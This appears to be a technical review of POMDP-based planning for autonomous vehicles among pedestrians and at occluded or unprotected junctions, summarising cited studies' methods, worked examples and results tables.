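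Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, point out that most driving benchmarks still use the IDM as their only model of reactive traffic. They trained learned planners in simulations where every car ran a copy of the same program, then tested them among IDM drivers. With a simple reward, the planner caused almost no collisions among its own copies, but its collision rate among IDM drivers was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training. A POMDP planner has an advantage because it updates its belief about each driver during the encounter, but it can only choose among the kinds of driver in its model. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) offers one way around this limit, keeping the POMDP for a merging car but using a learned model to predict what other drivers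 will do.

The drivers in both studies keep the same disposition throughout. This is a fair approximation of driving style for a task that lasts half a minute. Kesting and colleagues describe drivers who leave longer gaps after sitting in a traffic jam, but they say this adjustment typically takes five minutes. Intentions change much faster, and *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) cites evidence that drivers changing lanes switch at random between distinct modes of behaviour, and models them that way. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), the ego vehicle has to change lanes before an exit, but the gap is too small unless the driver beside it decides to brake, so the ego vehicle has to encourage that decision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer left such decisions out of their model and expected a planner that included them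 to gain more than theirs did.

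## Driving among pedestrians whose destinations are unknown

People on a plaza walk in every direction, so the most useful thing for a planner to estimate about a pedestrian is their destination, which is the main hidden state in research on driving among pedestrians. Freeway traffic all moves in the same direction, and planners there gain most from estimating how each driver behaves.

### A short list of destinations

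A pedestrian could be heading for any point on the map, which is too many possibilities for a simple belief. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, 2012) proposed giving each pedestrian a short, finite list of possible goal locations and modeling how someone walking to each goal would move. The planner then only has to infer which model best fits the pedestrian's observed movement.

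The vehicle can see positions and speeds, so it needs a belief only about the pedestrian's goal. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of visible positions and speeds, and four goals. An ordinary POMDP solver would work with beliefs of 40,000 probabilities. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a variant called a mixed observability Markov decision process, which treats the visible part as known and keeps a belief of only four probabilities. This reduced computation enough for them to work out a whole policy before the vehicle set off.

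They compared it in simulation with a planner that updated the same belief but acted as if the most likely goal were certain. They tuned the rewards so that both planners would take about the same time, then counted an accident whenever the vehicle came within a set distance of the pedestrian. At a zebra crossing, with no noise in the vehicle's motion, the planner that assumed the most likely goal had accidents in 4.8 percent of 4,500 runs, and the POMDP-style planner had none.

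The difference came from how each planner acted just before the pedestrian's goal became clear. For the first five seconds, a pedestrian who is going to cross walks the same way as one who is going straight on, so the belief gives the two goals nearly equal probability. If going straight on is slightly more probable, the likeliest-goal planner holds its speed. A second later the pedestrian is crossing, and the vehicle can neither stop in time nor get past. The other planner speeds up while the goal is still unclear, because the vehicle will then be clear of the crossing whichever way the pedestrian goes.

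The advantage shrank when people walked more erratically. On a road where pedestrians could cross anywhere, the accident rates rose from 2.5 and 0.3 percent without noise to 5.8 and 5.0 percent with the most noise. Hedging between goals helps less when the next few steps reveal little about which goal a pedestrian has.

### A golf cart on a university plaza

A policy computed in advance suits only the environment it was designed for. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also had to run a separate controller for each pedestrian and take the most cautious action. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, removed both limits by searching a belief tree while driving, with the six nearest pedestrians in the same tree.

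The method was tested on a plaza of about 70 m by 60 m at the National University of Singapore. Each pedestrian could be standing still or heading for one of five destinations, such as a bus stop or a shop entrance. The model assumes that people walk straight towards their destination at a constant speed, with a small random error in direction.

In an invented example, suppose the error in direction has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, and the planner gives even odds to the bus stop and a restaurant. The person takes a step that is 10 degrees off the line to the bus stop and 70 degrees off the line to the restaurant. Someone going to the bus stop is about 14 times as likely to take that step as someone going to the restaurant, so the probability that the person is going to the bus stop rises to 0.94. If the step were only 20 degrees off the line to the restaurant, the probability would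 rise to 0.54.

People also change their minds, so Bai and colleagues never let the probability of any destination fall to zero. Bayes' rule could not raise it again. In one test run, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. Standing still soon became the most likely of the six options, but the cart kept slowing because there was still a substantial chance that the person would walk into its path. It sped up only once it was nearly certain that the person was standing still.

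The planner had three actions: accelerate at 0.5 m/s², hold the speed, or decelerate at 0.5 m/s². The reward included a very large penalty for getting too close to a pedestrian, a large bonus for arriving and a small penalty for each change of speed. It also fell at every step by (v_max − v) ÷ v_max, which is 0.5 at half speed and 1 when the cart is stationary. This term keeps the planner from waiting until the plaza is empty.

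Even with positions rounded to half a metre, about 10³¹ different observations were possible. Bai and colleagues used DESPOT, whose random scenarios include only a tiny fraction of them. Where the search tree stops, DESPOT makes two quick estimates of what would follow. The low one comes from simulating a cart that speeds up if the nearest pedestrian is far away and slows down if they are close. The high one assumes that the cart drives at full speed with nobody around. The two estimates guide the search towards the branches worth extending. The planner looked up to 90 steps ahead and had a third of a second for each decision.

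The vehicle was a Yamaha golf cart with a laser scanner, a webcam and a single four-core computer. Its top speed was 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, and an emergency brake came on if anyone was within 0.5 m. It drove through a crowd of almost 30 people, but Bai and colleagues described individual runs without giving overall statistics, because they could not recreate the same crowd to test a second planner.

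They made the comparison in simulation instead, playing back recorded pedestrians in more than 10,000 trials. The other controller used the simple rule about near and far pedestrians, and the rest of the system was the same. The POMDP planner reduced the rate of near misses, defined as passing within 0.5 m of someone at more than 1 m/s, from 1.92 to 0.43 percent. It also reduced the average travel time from 48.4 s to 38.6 s and the total change in speed by about a fifth.

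Bai and colleagues called the study preliminary and acknowledged that the baseline planner was weak. The baseline did not use the belief, so the trials show the value of planning ahead with some model of pedestrians, but not how much of that value comes from handling uncertainty. The most-likely-goal planner from 2012 would have been a harder test.

### One path, three speeds

The POMDP on the golf cart controlled only the speed. A separate program, hybrid A\*, chose the path by joining short drivable arcs, each 0.6 m long, with 37 possible changes of direction at each joint. It searched for the path with the lowest score, adding to the score for sharp bends and for passing near obstacles or people. If a pedestrian's destination was very uncertain, it added a wide penalty zone around where they were standing. Otherwise it put the zone along their most likely path.

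Both programs replanned several times a second, so the cart could still turn away from a crowd. But each search over speeds assumed that the cart would stay on the current path.

This made the search practical. DESPOT limits the number of observations it considers but still branches on every action, so three speed changes give 243 possible sequences over five steps. Combining them with 37 changes of direction would give 111 actions and about 17 billion sequences. A fixed path also simplifies the quick estimates, since the simulated cart only has to follow it. Bai and colleagues could also test the two programs separately.

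The restriction excludes any plan in which the steering depends on what the cart sees later. Suppose a pedestrian beside the path will cross with probability 0.5. Slowing down to find out takes the cart 1 s. If the person crosses, waiting takes 4 s more, but steering behind them takes only 1 s more. For slowing down first, a search that includes steering computes an expected delay of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 s, while a search along a fixed path computes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 s.

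Hybrid A\* might well find a path around the person once they had stepped out, but the speed search cannot take that into account, which can change what the cart does now. If the designer treats the risk of hurrying past first as equivalent to 2 s of delay, the speed-only search hurries past, although slowing down and then steering around the person would be better.

In *LeTS-Drive*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) similarly objected to planning steering and speed separately, because human drivers often speed up and steer at the same time to get through a crowd. Their system searched over steering and speed together, using neural networks to pick out promising branches. They trained these networks on a path-first planner's choices.

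### Letting the search steer

Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg (2022), in *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning*, measured how much the restriction hurts performance. They simulated a field 100 m square with 100 to 400 pedestrians, each walking to one of its four corners. One planner followed Bai and colleagues' design, while the other let the POMDP choose both heading and speed. Both used DESPOT, considered the six nearest pedestrians and had half a second per decision.

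The main difficulty was making the quick estimate at the end of each branch. Once the search includes steering, the vehicle may end up almost anywhere, and the program needs a path to the goal from each of those places. Gupta and colleagues computed these paths once for the whole field. One of their two methods simulates a wave that spreads from the goal around the obstacles and records when it reaches each point. The vehicle can then reach the goal from anywhere on the field by moving towards earlier arrival times.

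They also limited the actions to 11. A moving vehicle could turn at constant speed or change speed while going straight, but could not do both in the same step.

The table gives averages over 100 runs for the open field. The first vehicle could turn freely and had a top speed of 2 m/s, while the second steered like a car and could reach 4 m/s.

| Vehicle | Pedestrians | Travel time, path first | Travel time, joint search | Sudden stops, path first | Sudden stops, joint search |
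|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns freely | 100 | 77.0 s | 64.0 s | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Turns freely | 400 | 115.9 s | 90.0 s | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| Steers like a car | 100 | 53.6 s | 36.5 s | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Steers like a car | 400 | 110.4 s | 81.1 s | 3.98 | 3.54 |

With the wave method, joint search cut the freely turning vehicle's travel time by 11 to 22 percent across three layouts, two of which had obstacles. It cut the car-like vehicle's travel time by 27 to 40 percent. Gupta and colleagues explain that the path-first planner's path often led towards a collision, and the planner could then only slow the vehicle down or stop it. The joint planner moved the vehicle into empty space closer to the goal.

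No moving vehicle came within 1 m of a pedestrian under either planner, so joint search could not improve on the main safety measure. Results for sudden stops were mixed. In dense crowds, the freely turning vehicle stopped suddenly more often with joint search, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to coarser steering. Joint search used only eight headings, because DESPOT works poorly with long lists of actions, while hybrid A\* used 36.

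This is direct evidence that separating two layers of a planner can waste a good deal of time, though the separation may not account for the whole difference, because the path-first planner spent 0.15 s of each half-second on its path and the two planners used different quick estimates. The field had no lanes or kerbs, and a car on a narrow street would probably gain less from steering because it has less room to go round people.

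A newer experiment did find a difference in safety. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, simulated a robot that has to reach a moving person in a crowd, such as a doctor walking between hospital rooms. They ran 500 trials for each planner and crowd size. With 50 people on a field 50 m square, the planners succeeded about equally often. With 200 people, twice the highest density of the 2022 study, the joint planner reached its target without coming too close to anyone in 97 percent of trials. A path-first planner that aimed for the target's predicted position did so in 66 percent of trials, and one that aimed for the target's current position did so in 44 percent.

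Better prediction in the path planner therefore narrowed the gap from 53 percentage points to 31. In a second test, where the robot also had to estimate the target's position, the joint planner travelled further than the better path-first planner but arrived sooner, averaging 98 s instead of 114 s.

All of these figures come from simulation. *Efficient Continuous Space BeliefMDP Solutions for Navigation and Active Sensing* (Gupta, 2024) reports that joint search also beat the two-step method in real-world tests with a car-like vehicle, but gives no numbers.

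### Pedestrians who make way

In Bai and colleagues' model, and in the simulated crowds of the 2022 and 2026 experiments, pedestrians walk towards their goals whatever the vehicle does. A planner built on this assumption may wait for a gap in a crowd that would have parted for the vehicle. *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) keeps the hidden destinations and the path-first design, but models pedestrians as avoiding collisions instead of walking in straight lines.

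They started from an existing model called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance). If two people are about to collide, ORCA finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it, and each person makes half of that change. Each then picks the safe velocity closest to the one they prefer.

This rule makes people freeze. Suppose someone wants to walk forward at 1.2 m/s, and the only safe choices are to stop or to turn 90 degrees at full speed. ORCA in effect compares squared distances from the preferred velocity, which are 1.44 for stopping and 2.88 for turning, so the person stops. Luo and colleagues added a penalty for losing speed:

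‖v − v_pref‖² + (1/ρ) × | ‖v‖² − ‖v_pref‖² |

Here v is the velocity being considered, v_pref is the preferred velocity and ρ is the person's patience, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 while they are held up. Stopping and turning now both score 2.88 at full patience. When patience reaches 0.1, the score for stopping rises to 15.84 while turning stays at 2.88, so the person walks round.

Luo and colleagues also changed how the model splits the work of avoiding a collision between a pedestrian and a vehicle, since a car cannot sidestep. Within 1.5 m of the vehicle, the pedestrian's share rises steadily from 50 percent to as much as 95 percent.

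The predictions were tested on 46 recorded walks, with each model given the person's true destination. PORCA predicted 80 percent of the walks to within an average of 0.4 m over three seconds, compared with 76 percent for ORCA and 67 percent for a straight line to the destination.

The effect on driving was larger. In a simulated crowd walking towards the vehicle, the POMDP planner took 62.6 s with straight-line predictions and 34.6 s with PORCA. Among 150 people with seven destinations, it took 105.2 s with straight-line predictions and 74.4 s with PORCA. Neither version hit anyone in the successful trials. With PORCA, the planner moved the vehicle slowly forward when people were standing in its way, and they stepped aside. A controller with the near-and-far rule waited for them and never reached its destination.

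The simulated pedestrians also followed PORCA, so the planner had a perfect model of how they would react. A real pedestrian looking at a phone might not step aside. The planner has no belief about whether a pedestrian will do so, because the only hidden quantity is the destination. The merging trials by Kruse and colleagues showed how badly a planner can do when it assumes cooperation and doesn't get it. Luo and colleagues also drove a robot scooter through real crowds on a campus plaza at up to 1 m/s. It avoided the pedestrians in every trial, but they do not say how many trials there were.

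The comparison also included a planner that steered and changed speed together but ignored uncertainty about people's destinations. It crossed the crowd of 150 in 50.5 s, with collisions in 2.3 percent of trials. Part of its speed came from driving aggressively, so steering cannot account for all of the 24 s it saved.

A planner can also treat people's reactions as hidden. In a test from *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), a robot crossed a hall where some people were shy and avoided it, while others were curious. The robot had to infer who was shy and who was curious, and it could yell. It needed 77 steps on average when everyone was shy and 124 when everyone was curious, because it took detours around the curious people. Bumps also rose from none to 0.8 per crossing.

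### A path-first planner in 2025

Path-first planning is still used. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) combines it with machine learning. One neural network predicts where other road users will go, hybrid A\* plans a path around those predictions, and a POMDP planner based on DESPOT chooses the speed.

A second network makes the POMDP search shorter. It estimates how good a belief is and how confident it is in that estimate. HyPlan uses the network's value as its high estimate, and the low estimate moves towards the same value as confidence grows:

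low estimate = (1 − φ) × simple estimate + φ × network's estimate

The confidence φ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the low and high estimates are equal, so the planner has nothing left to search below that point. HyPlan examined about 16 beliefs per search on average, compared with 543 for a similar planner without learning.

Pfaffmann and colleagues tested it on CARLA-CTS2, a set of about 23,000 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. The scenes come from nine situations that a German accident study identified as the most critical. They used half of the scenes for testing. The table shows four of the seven methods.

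| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |
| LEADER, a POMDP planner with learned guidance | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| POMDP planner without learning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| NavPPO, a learned driver without search | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |

HyPlan was the safest of the seven methods and the slowest to reach the goal. Its crash rate was almost the same as LEADER's, so its clearest advantage was having fewer near misses. The crash rates are high because the benchmark consists of dangerous moments, so they are poor estimates of crash rates in ordinary driving.

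The shortcut is safe only if the network's confidence is reliable. Pfaffmann and colleagues corrected this confidence using a separate set of scenes. Without the correction, the network's confidence was too high and the search stopped too early, making this version of HyPlan the fastest and the least safe.

All seven methods steered along a hybrid A\* path, so the differences between them come from how they chose their speed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many of the remaining crashes a planner could avoid by steering.

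## Crossing and turning at junctions without a protected signal

Without a signal to stop conflicting traffic, a driver turning left across oncoming cars or joining a main road from a side street has to find a gap. The path through the junction is more or less fixed, so the main decision is when to go. Buildings and parked vehicles often hide the traffic that the car has to yield to. A wrong decision can leave the car sideways in front of a fast vehicle, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

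### A T-junction in plain view

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) models a car waiting to turn left or right at a T-junction, with traffic coming from both sides. It cites US government figures that 40 percent of accidents happen at intersections. As on the golf cart, a separate program supplies the path and the POMDP controls only the speed. Every 0.25 s it picks one of four accelerations: +2, 0, −2 or −4 m/s².

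The state contains the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every car. It also contains a hidden label for whether each of the other drivers is holding a constant speed or a constant acceleration (including steady braking). A driver can switch labels at any step with a fixed probability. The sensors measure position and speed, with typical errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, but not acceleration.

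The program maintains the belief by running two Kalman filters for each car. Each filter estimates the car's motion with a margin of error, predicts the next measurement, and corrects the estimate when the measurement arrives. One filter assumes constant speed and the other constant acceleration, and the label whose filter predicts better gains probability. If a car approaching at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², it is travelling at 9.5 m/s after 0.25 s. This differs from the constant-speed prediction by five times the typical sensor error, so the belief soon shifts towards braking.

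The planner searches with POMCP, running 2,000 simulations per decision and looking up to 15 steps (3.75 s) ahead. Because positions and speeds are continuous, Bouton and colleagues limited how many branches can follow each action (about 16 after 1,000 visits). As on the freeway, this limit can push the search towards the QMDP answer, but that probably matters little at this junction, where the car has an open view and gets the same measurements whatever it does.

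The competing method was a simple threshold rule. It estimates how soon each approaching car will arrive by dividing the car's distance by its speed. The autonomous car starts its turn once this time has exceeded a threshold in two consecutive checks. Bouton and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 s because it led to no collisions in a thousand simulations. At that threshold, a car travelling at the maximum speed of 50 km/h must be more than 62 m away. The rule ignores braking, so the autonomous car waits for a car that is 40 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, even if that car is clearly slowing down.

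The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which the planner had no access to. This made the test harder than the freeway study, where the planner and the traffic used the same formulas. The table gives averages over a thousand simulations of each turn.

| Measure | Right turn, POMDP | Right turn, threshold | Left turn, POMDP | Left turn, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cross | 10.65 s | 10.73 s | 10.37 s | 10.77 s |
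| Time other traffic spent braking | 0.37 s | 0.12 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s |
| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Completed turns | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |

The POMDP planner saved less than half a second in these conditions. In heavier traffic, when the chance of a car coming through each second rose from 0.2 to 0.5, it completed right turns an average of 6.12 s sooner than the threshold rule, still without collisions. It also made other drivers brake more, because the reward did not discourage this.

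Bouton and colleagues attribute the POMDP planner's two collisions on left turns to its crude model of other drivers, which mispredicted their positions 2.5 s ahead by an average of 2.15 m. The threshold rule had no collisions in a thousand runs, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so the trials don't prove that it is safer on left turns. On right turns, Bouton and colleagues also varied the settings of both methods and found that the POMDP planner had the better trade-off between collisions and crossing time.

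### Road users who may not exist

The cars in those trials were all visible, so the planner could base its belief about each one on a measurement. It has no measurement of a car hidden behind a house, and there may be no car there at all. Bouton (2018), in *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, proposed including parked trucks and other obstacles in the state, so that the planner can work out which areas they hide and reason about undetected road users there. To keep this manageable, he suggested solving the problem for groups of three, such as the ego vehicle, a pedestrian and an obstacle, and then combining the results. The combined policy is no longer optimal, but it can handle many more road users.

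*Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, by Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues at ZF Friedrichshafen and the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner that adds phantom road users to the state to represent people and vehicles that might be out of sight. The planner first calculates which areas the sensors can see. It then searches the map along the route for hidden places that matter, such as pedestrian crossings, bus stops and lanes with priority over the ego vehicle's lane, and puts a phantom at the edge of the visible area in each one. The phantom is infinitely long, so a single object represents a car at the edge and every car that could be further back.

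Each phantom has a probability of coming out into view:

appearance probability = K × (D − d) ÷ D + u ÷ L

In the first term, K is higher near a crossing or a bus stop than on an ordinary stretch of road. The term shrinks as the distance d from that place grows, and is zero beyond the distance D. The second term depends on u, the length of road that becomes visible to the ego vehicle after it moves, and L, the length of road on which the designer expects one road user. The program limits the total to 1.

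For example, suppose K is 0.1, D is 20 m and a phantom pedestrian starts 5 m from a crossing. The first term is then 0.075. If the car moves forward and 2 m more of a path comes into view, where the designer expects one person every 50 m, the second term adds 0.04. The total is 0.115, so in about one simulation in nine the pedestrian steps out and walks across at 1.25 m/s. In the others, the phantom moves back to the new edge of the visible area. A phantom vehicle that appears drives at the highest speed allowed in its lane.

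### Why creeping forward can be the best action

Consider an invented example in which a wall hides the road to the left, and there is a 10 percent chance that a car behind it is close enough to hit the ego vehicle. A collision counts as much as 1,000 s of delay, so going immediately has an expected penalty of 100 s. The best choice is to creep forward for 2 s, which reveals the road. If a car is coming, the ego vehicle waits another 5 s, so the expected delay is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 s. Standing still for a second doesn't help, because any car that was behind the wall may have passed by then, but another may have arrived, so the probability stays at about 10 percent.

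A QMDP planner would never leave the line. It assumes the state will be fully known after the next step, so it calculates a delay of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 s for standing still for 1 s and 2.5 s for creeping. It chooses to stand still, and a second later it makes the same choice because its belief hasn't changed. Unlike on the freeway, the car has to choose a particular move to learn anything.

A planner can also get stuck if its assumptions are too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a version that assumed a phantom would always emerge at the maximum speed. In that version, at a pedestrian crossing partly hidden by a parked car, every simulated move forward put a pedestrian in the self-driving car's path, so the planner stopped the car. The view from the stopped car didn't change, so the planner kept it there and it never crossed. The car also got stuck when leaving a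 bus stop with a pedestrian hidden in front of a bus.

When the planner used appearance probabilities, the car approached the crossing slowly, stopped for the two pedestrians who came out, and then drove on. It waited until they had left the road completely, because they could have blocked its view of somebody coming the other way. In a third test, a truck blocked the view during a left turn at a junction without signals. The car crept forward for about three seconds until it could see the vehicle behind the truck, let that vehicle pass, and then turned. Its speed was close to that of a planner given everyone's position.

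These tests show that the method can avoid deadlock, but not how often it would hit someone, because Zhang and colleagues describe individual simulated scenes and don't report collision rates. Their penalty for hitting a phantom is also questionable, at a tenth of the penalty for hitting a visible road user. A hidden pedestrian who steps out is as vulnerable as a visible one, and the appearance probability already accounts for the chance that nobody is there, so the smaller penalty discounts the danger a second time.

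### Trials with model cars

McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, tested another way of representing unseen traffic on cars built at one-tenth scale. Their program divides each lane into short segments and estimates the probability that a car occupies each one. It then adds up the danger from all the segments:

risk = Σᵢ P(car in segment i) × P(incident if a car is in segment i)

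Incidents include collisions, near misses and forcing another driver to brake. The probability of an incident is 1 if a car in that segment would be too close to stop comfortably, and 0 if the car could not arrive before the ego vehicle had cleared the junction. Between those distances, the probability falls as distance increases, because a driver further away has more chance to notice and react. The ego vehicle goes only when the total risk is below 0.02.

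In the experiments, a segment that the ego vehicle had never seen had a 5 percent chance of containing a car, so one hidden segment within stopping distance was enough to keep the ego vehicle waiting. In the program's sensor model, the sensors detected 85 percent of visible cars and reported a car in 5 percent of empty segments. At these rates, one look that shows no car reduces the probability for that segment from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent, and a second such look reduces it to about 0.1 percent if nothing has moved in the meantime.

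The car creeps forward by a fixed rule instead of a search. If the risk is too high, its speed falls in proportion to the distance left before the junction, so it moves at half speed halfway through the approach. It gathers observations as it goes and stops at the edge of the junction if the risk hasn't dropped.

McGill and colleagues had the car turn left into a loop of six other cars while a computer blocked part of its view. They compared their method with a rule that turned the car as soon as a large enough gap was visible. They also tried a shared mode, in which a person chose the speed and the program could override it. A trial succeeded if the car completed the turn without touching another car.

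| Control | Risk estimate | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 77% of 30 trials | 75% of 20 trials |
| Person with automatic override | 85% of 20 trials | 65% of 20 trials |
| Both together | 80% of 50 trials | 70% of 40 trials |

A person driving without help succeeded in 90 percent of 20 trials. With so few trials, the overall difference between 80 and 70 percent could easily be due to chance, and the fully automated results are almost equal.

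Tuning also made a large difference. When the other cars drove at 0.75 m/s, the risk method succeeded in 90 percent of automated trials and the gap rule in 70 percent. At 0.5 m/s, the gap rule failed every time there were cars nearby, because it turned into the first visible gap regardless of what was hidden. McGill and colleagues then widened the required gap from 0.2 m to 0.6 m, and the gap rule succeeded in 80 percent of trials, compared with 70 percent for the risk method. The gap rule's total of 75 percent is the average of its 70 and 80 percent results, so it seems to leave out the failures before the adjustment. The trials support accounting for hidden traffic, but they also show that a well-chosen gap can provide much of the same benefit.

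### What counts as safe enough

Planners for these junctions use different definitions of safety. A designer can penalize collisions and have the planner weigh that penalty against delay, as Bouton and colleagues did, or cap the probability of a collision and have the planner find the fastest plan under the cap. The strictest approach requires a plan that avoids a collision whatever other road users do, as long as they stay within stated limits such as a maximum speed.

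Suppose a car at a blocked junction has these options:

| Manoeuvre | Probability of a collision | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 0.5% | 0 s |
| Creep forward, then decide | 0.05% | 3 s |
| Wait until no collision is possible | 0% | 20 s |

If a collision counts as 100 s of delay, going now has the lowest total delay, at 0.5 s. If it counts as 10,000 s, creeping forward has the lowest total, at 8 s, compared with 20 s for waiting and 50 s for going now. The car also creeps forward if the probability of a collision is capped at 0.1 percent, but it waits if it must guarantee that no collision will occur.

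Penalties and caps lead to different choices when conditions change. Suppose heavier traffic raises the delay to 60 s for creeping and 100 s for waiting. With the 10,000 s penalty, creeping totals 65 s, so the planner goes immediately, which totals 50 s. The 0.1 percent cap still rules that out. But a cap does not reward reducing a risk that is already below it. With a cap of 1 percent, the car would go immediately even if creeping took only a tenth of a second longer.

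### Penalties and their weights

One objection to a penalty is that its size is arbitrary. In the T-junction study, each 0.25 s step subtracts about 5 from the reward and a collision subtracts 2,000. Without discounting, a collision counts the same as about 100 s of delay, so the planner would accept a 1 percent chance of a collision to save one second. Few passengers would agree to that. Bouton and colleagues chose values that separated the different outcomes by orders of magnitude, and didn't base them on a judgement about acceptable risk.

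Zhang and colleagues tuned their reward weights in simulation until the car behaved well. With a desired speed of 8 m/s, standing still subtracts 1,600 from the reward at each planning step, so waiting for about six steps is penalized as much as hitting a phantom.

Bouton replies that the designer can tune the penalty by trying many values, as in the freeway study, and choosing one with an acceptable collision rate and crossing time. The meaning of the number then matters much less. But a value that works in one situation may not work in another. The same rewards produced no collisions on right turns and two in a thousand on left turns. Bouton lists the lack of safety guarantees as an open problem.

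### Caps on the probability of a collision

A cap states the acceptable risk directly. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, added one to a POMDP for an unprotected left turn, in which the car has to cross oncoming traffic without a signal that stops it. A route planner can avoid some of these turns, but not all of them. The objective is to minimise the expected cost of a plan subject to:

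P(near collision within the planning horizon) ≤ Δ

In Huang and colleagues' simulation, one oncoming car either continues straight or slows down to yield. They asked several people to drive this car with a steering wheel and pedals, and used 100 recordings to learn the average path and its spread for each manoeuvre. The program compares the car's recent movement with both patterns, updates its belief, and discards any branch of the search that would break the cap. The manoeuvre it rated most probable was the true one in about 96 percent of test cases.

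The cap determines how sure the planner has to be that the other driver will yield. Suppose turning in front of a driver who continues straight always causes a near collision, and each slowing multiplies the odds of yielding by four, as on the freeway ramp. Starting from even odds, a cap of 10 percent requires odds of 9 to 1, which takes two slowings. A cap of 1 percent takes four slowings, and a cap of 0.1 percent takes five. Making the cap a hundred times stricter takes only three more slowings, if the factor of four is correct.

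Huang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each planner. The times are averages over the turns without a collision.

| Planner | Turns without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes both manoeuvres are always equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Assumes the other driver will yield | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Turns when the other car decelerates enough | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Updates its belief, with a 0.1% cap | 100% | 8.64 s |

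Estimating the other driver's intention saved about a second compared with the cautious planner. The deceleration rule failed when a driver who was continuing straight slowed briefly. A longer record of the car's movement helps prevent this mistake. Looser caps made turns faster but led to collisions when the program misjudged the other driver's intention. With a cap of 100 percent, the planner behaved like the one that assumed everybody would yield.

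The trials were also simple in that the ego vehicle knew the exact position of the only other car. A thousand trials are too few to confirm that the collision rate stays within the 0.1 percent cap, since a planner with a 0.2 percent collision rate would have about a 13 percent chance of completing them all safely.

*RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of caps on collision risk, using left turns across two oncoming lanes with up to four moving cars. Its planner calculates in advance the area that the ego vehicle could occupy during each manoeuvre, allowing for errors in steering and speed. During the drive, it receives a probability distribution for the position of every other car and adds up their probabilities of overlapping that area. It then chooses the best manoeuvre whose total is below the cap. Each plan ends with braking to a stop, which the planner also checks,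 so the car has a fallback if the next search fails.

| Cap | Crashes | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 8.87 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.75 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 8.19 s | 13.4 s |
| 0.20 | 1.3% | 6.09 s | 10.2 s |
| 0.50 | 4.4% | 5.89 s | 10.0 s |

Each row summarises 1,000 trials, and the times cover only successful turns. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.20 accounted for most of the time saved, but it also more than doubled the crash rate. Raising it again to 0.50 saved another 0.2 s and more than tripled the crash rate. The actual crash rates were far below the caps because the method is designed to overestimate the risk.

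Even the strictest of these caps would be too loose for public roads if the car took all the risk the cap allowed. A car making ten such turns a day with a 1 percent risk each time would crash about once every ten days. The experiments are useful for showing how the trade-off works, but not for choosing a cap for real traffic.

A cap on risk is only as reliable as the probabilities used to estimate that risk. Liu and colleagues gave their planner the distributions of the other cars' positions, so their trials test its calculations but not whether a real car could obtain such distributions. In the model-car trials, the automated car waited until its estimated risk was below 2 percent, yet it failed to complete the turn without contact in 23 percent of trials.

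Overestimating the risk, as Liu and colleagues do, gives some protection against small errors but doesn't help if the model leaves out a road user. A planner with a penalty has the same weakness, because it multiplies the penalty by the same uncertain probability. The cap at least makes the error easier to detect, since an engineer can compare the rate it allows with the measured rate.

### Guarantees against every permitted behaviour

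A planner can guarantee safety without probabilities by calculating each road user's reachable set. This set contains every place the road user could be at each future moment, given limits on speed and acceleration and sometimes the assumption that they obey traffic rules. A plan is safe if the ego vehicle never overlaps any of these sets. For hidden traffic, the calculation starts from the whole area the ego vehicle can't see.

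In *Foresee the Unseen*, Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) made these sets smaller by using earlier observations. Suppose a truck hides 30 m of road that the ego vehicle observed to be empty one second ago. If the calculation assumes a maximum speed of 14 m/s, a car could have entered only the first 14 m, so the remaining 16 m must still be empty. A planner that didn't use the earlier observation would have to allow for a car anywhere in the 30 m. In simulated junctions, the method significantly reduced crossing times without reducing safety.

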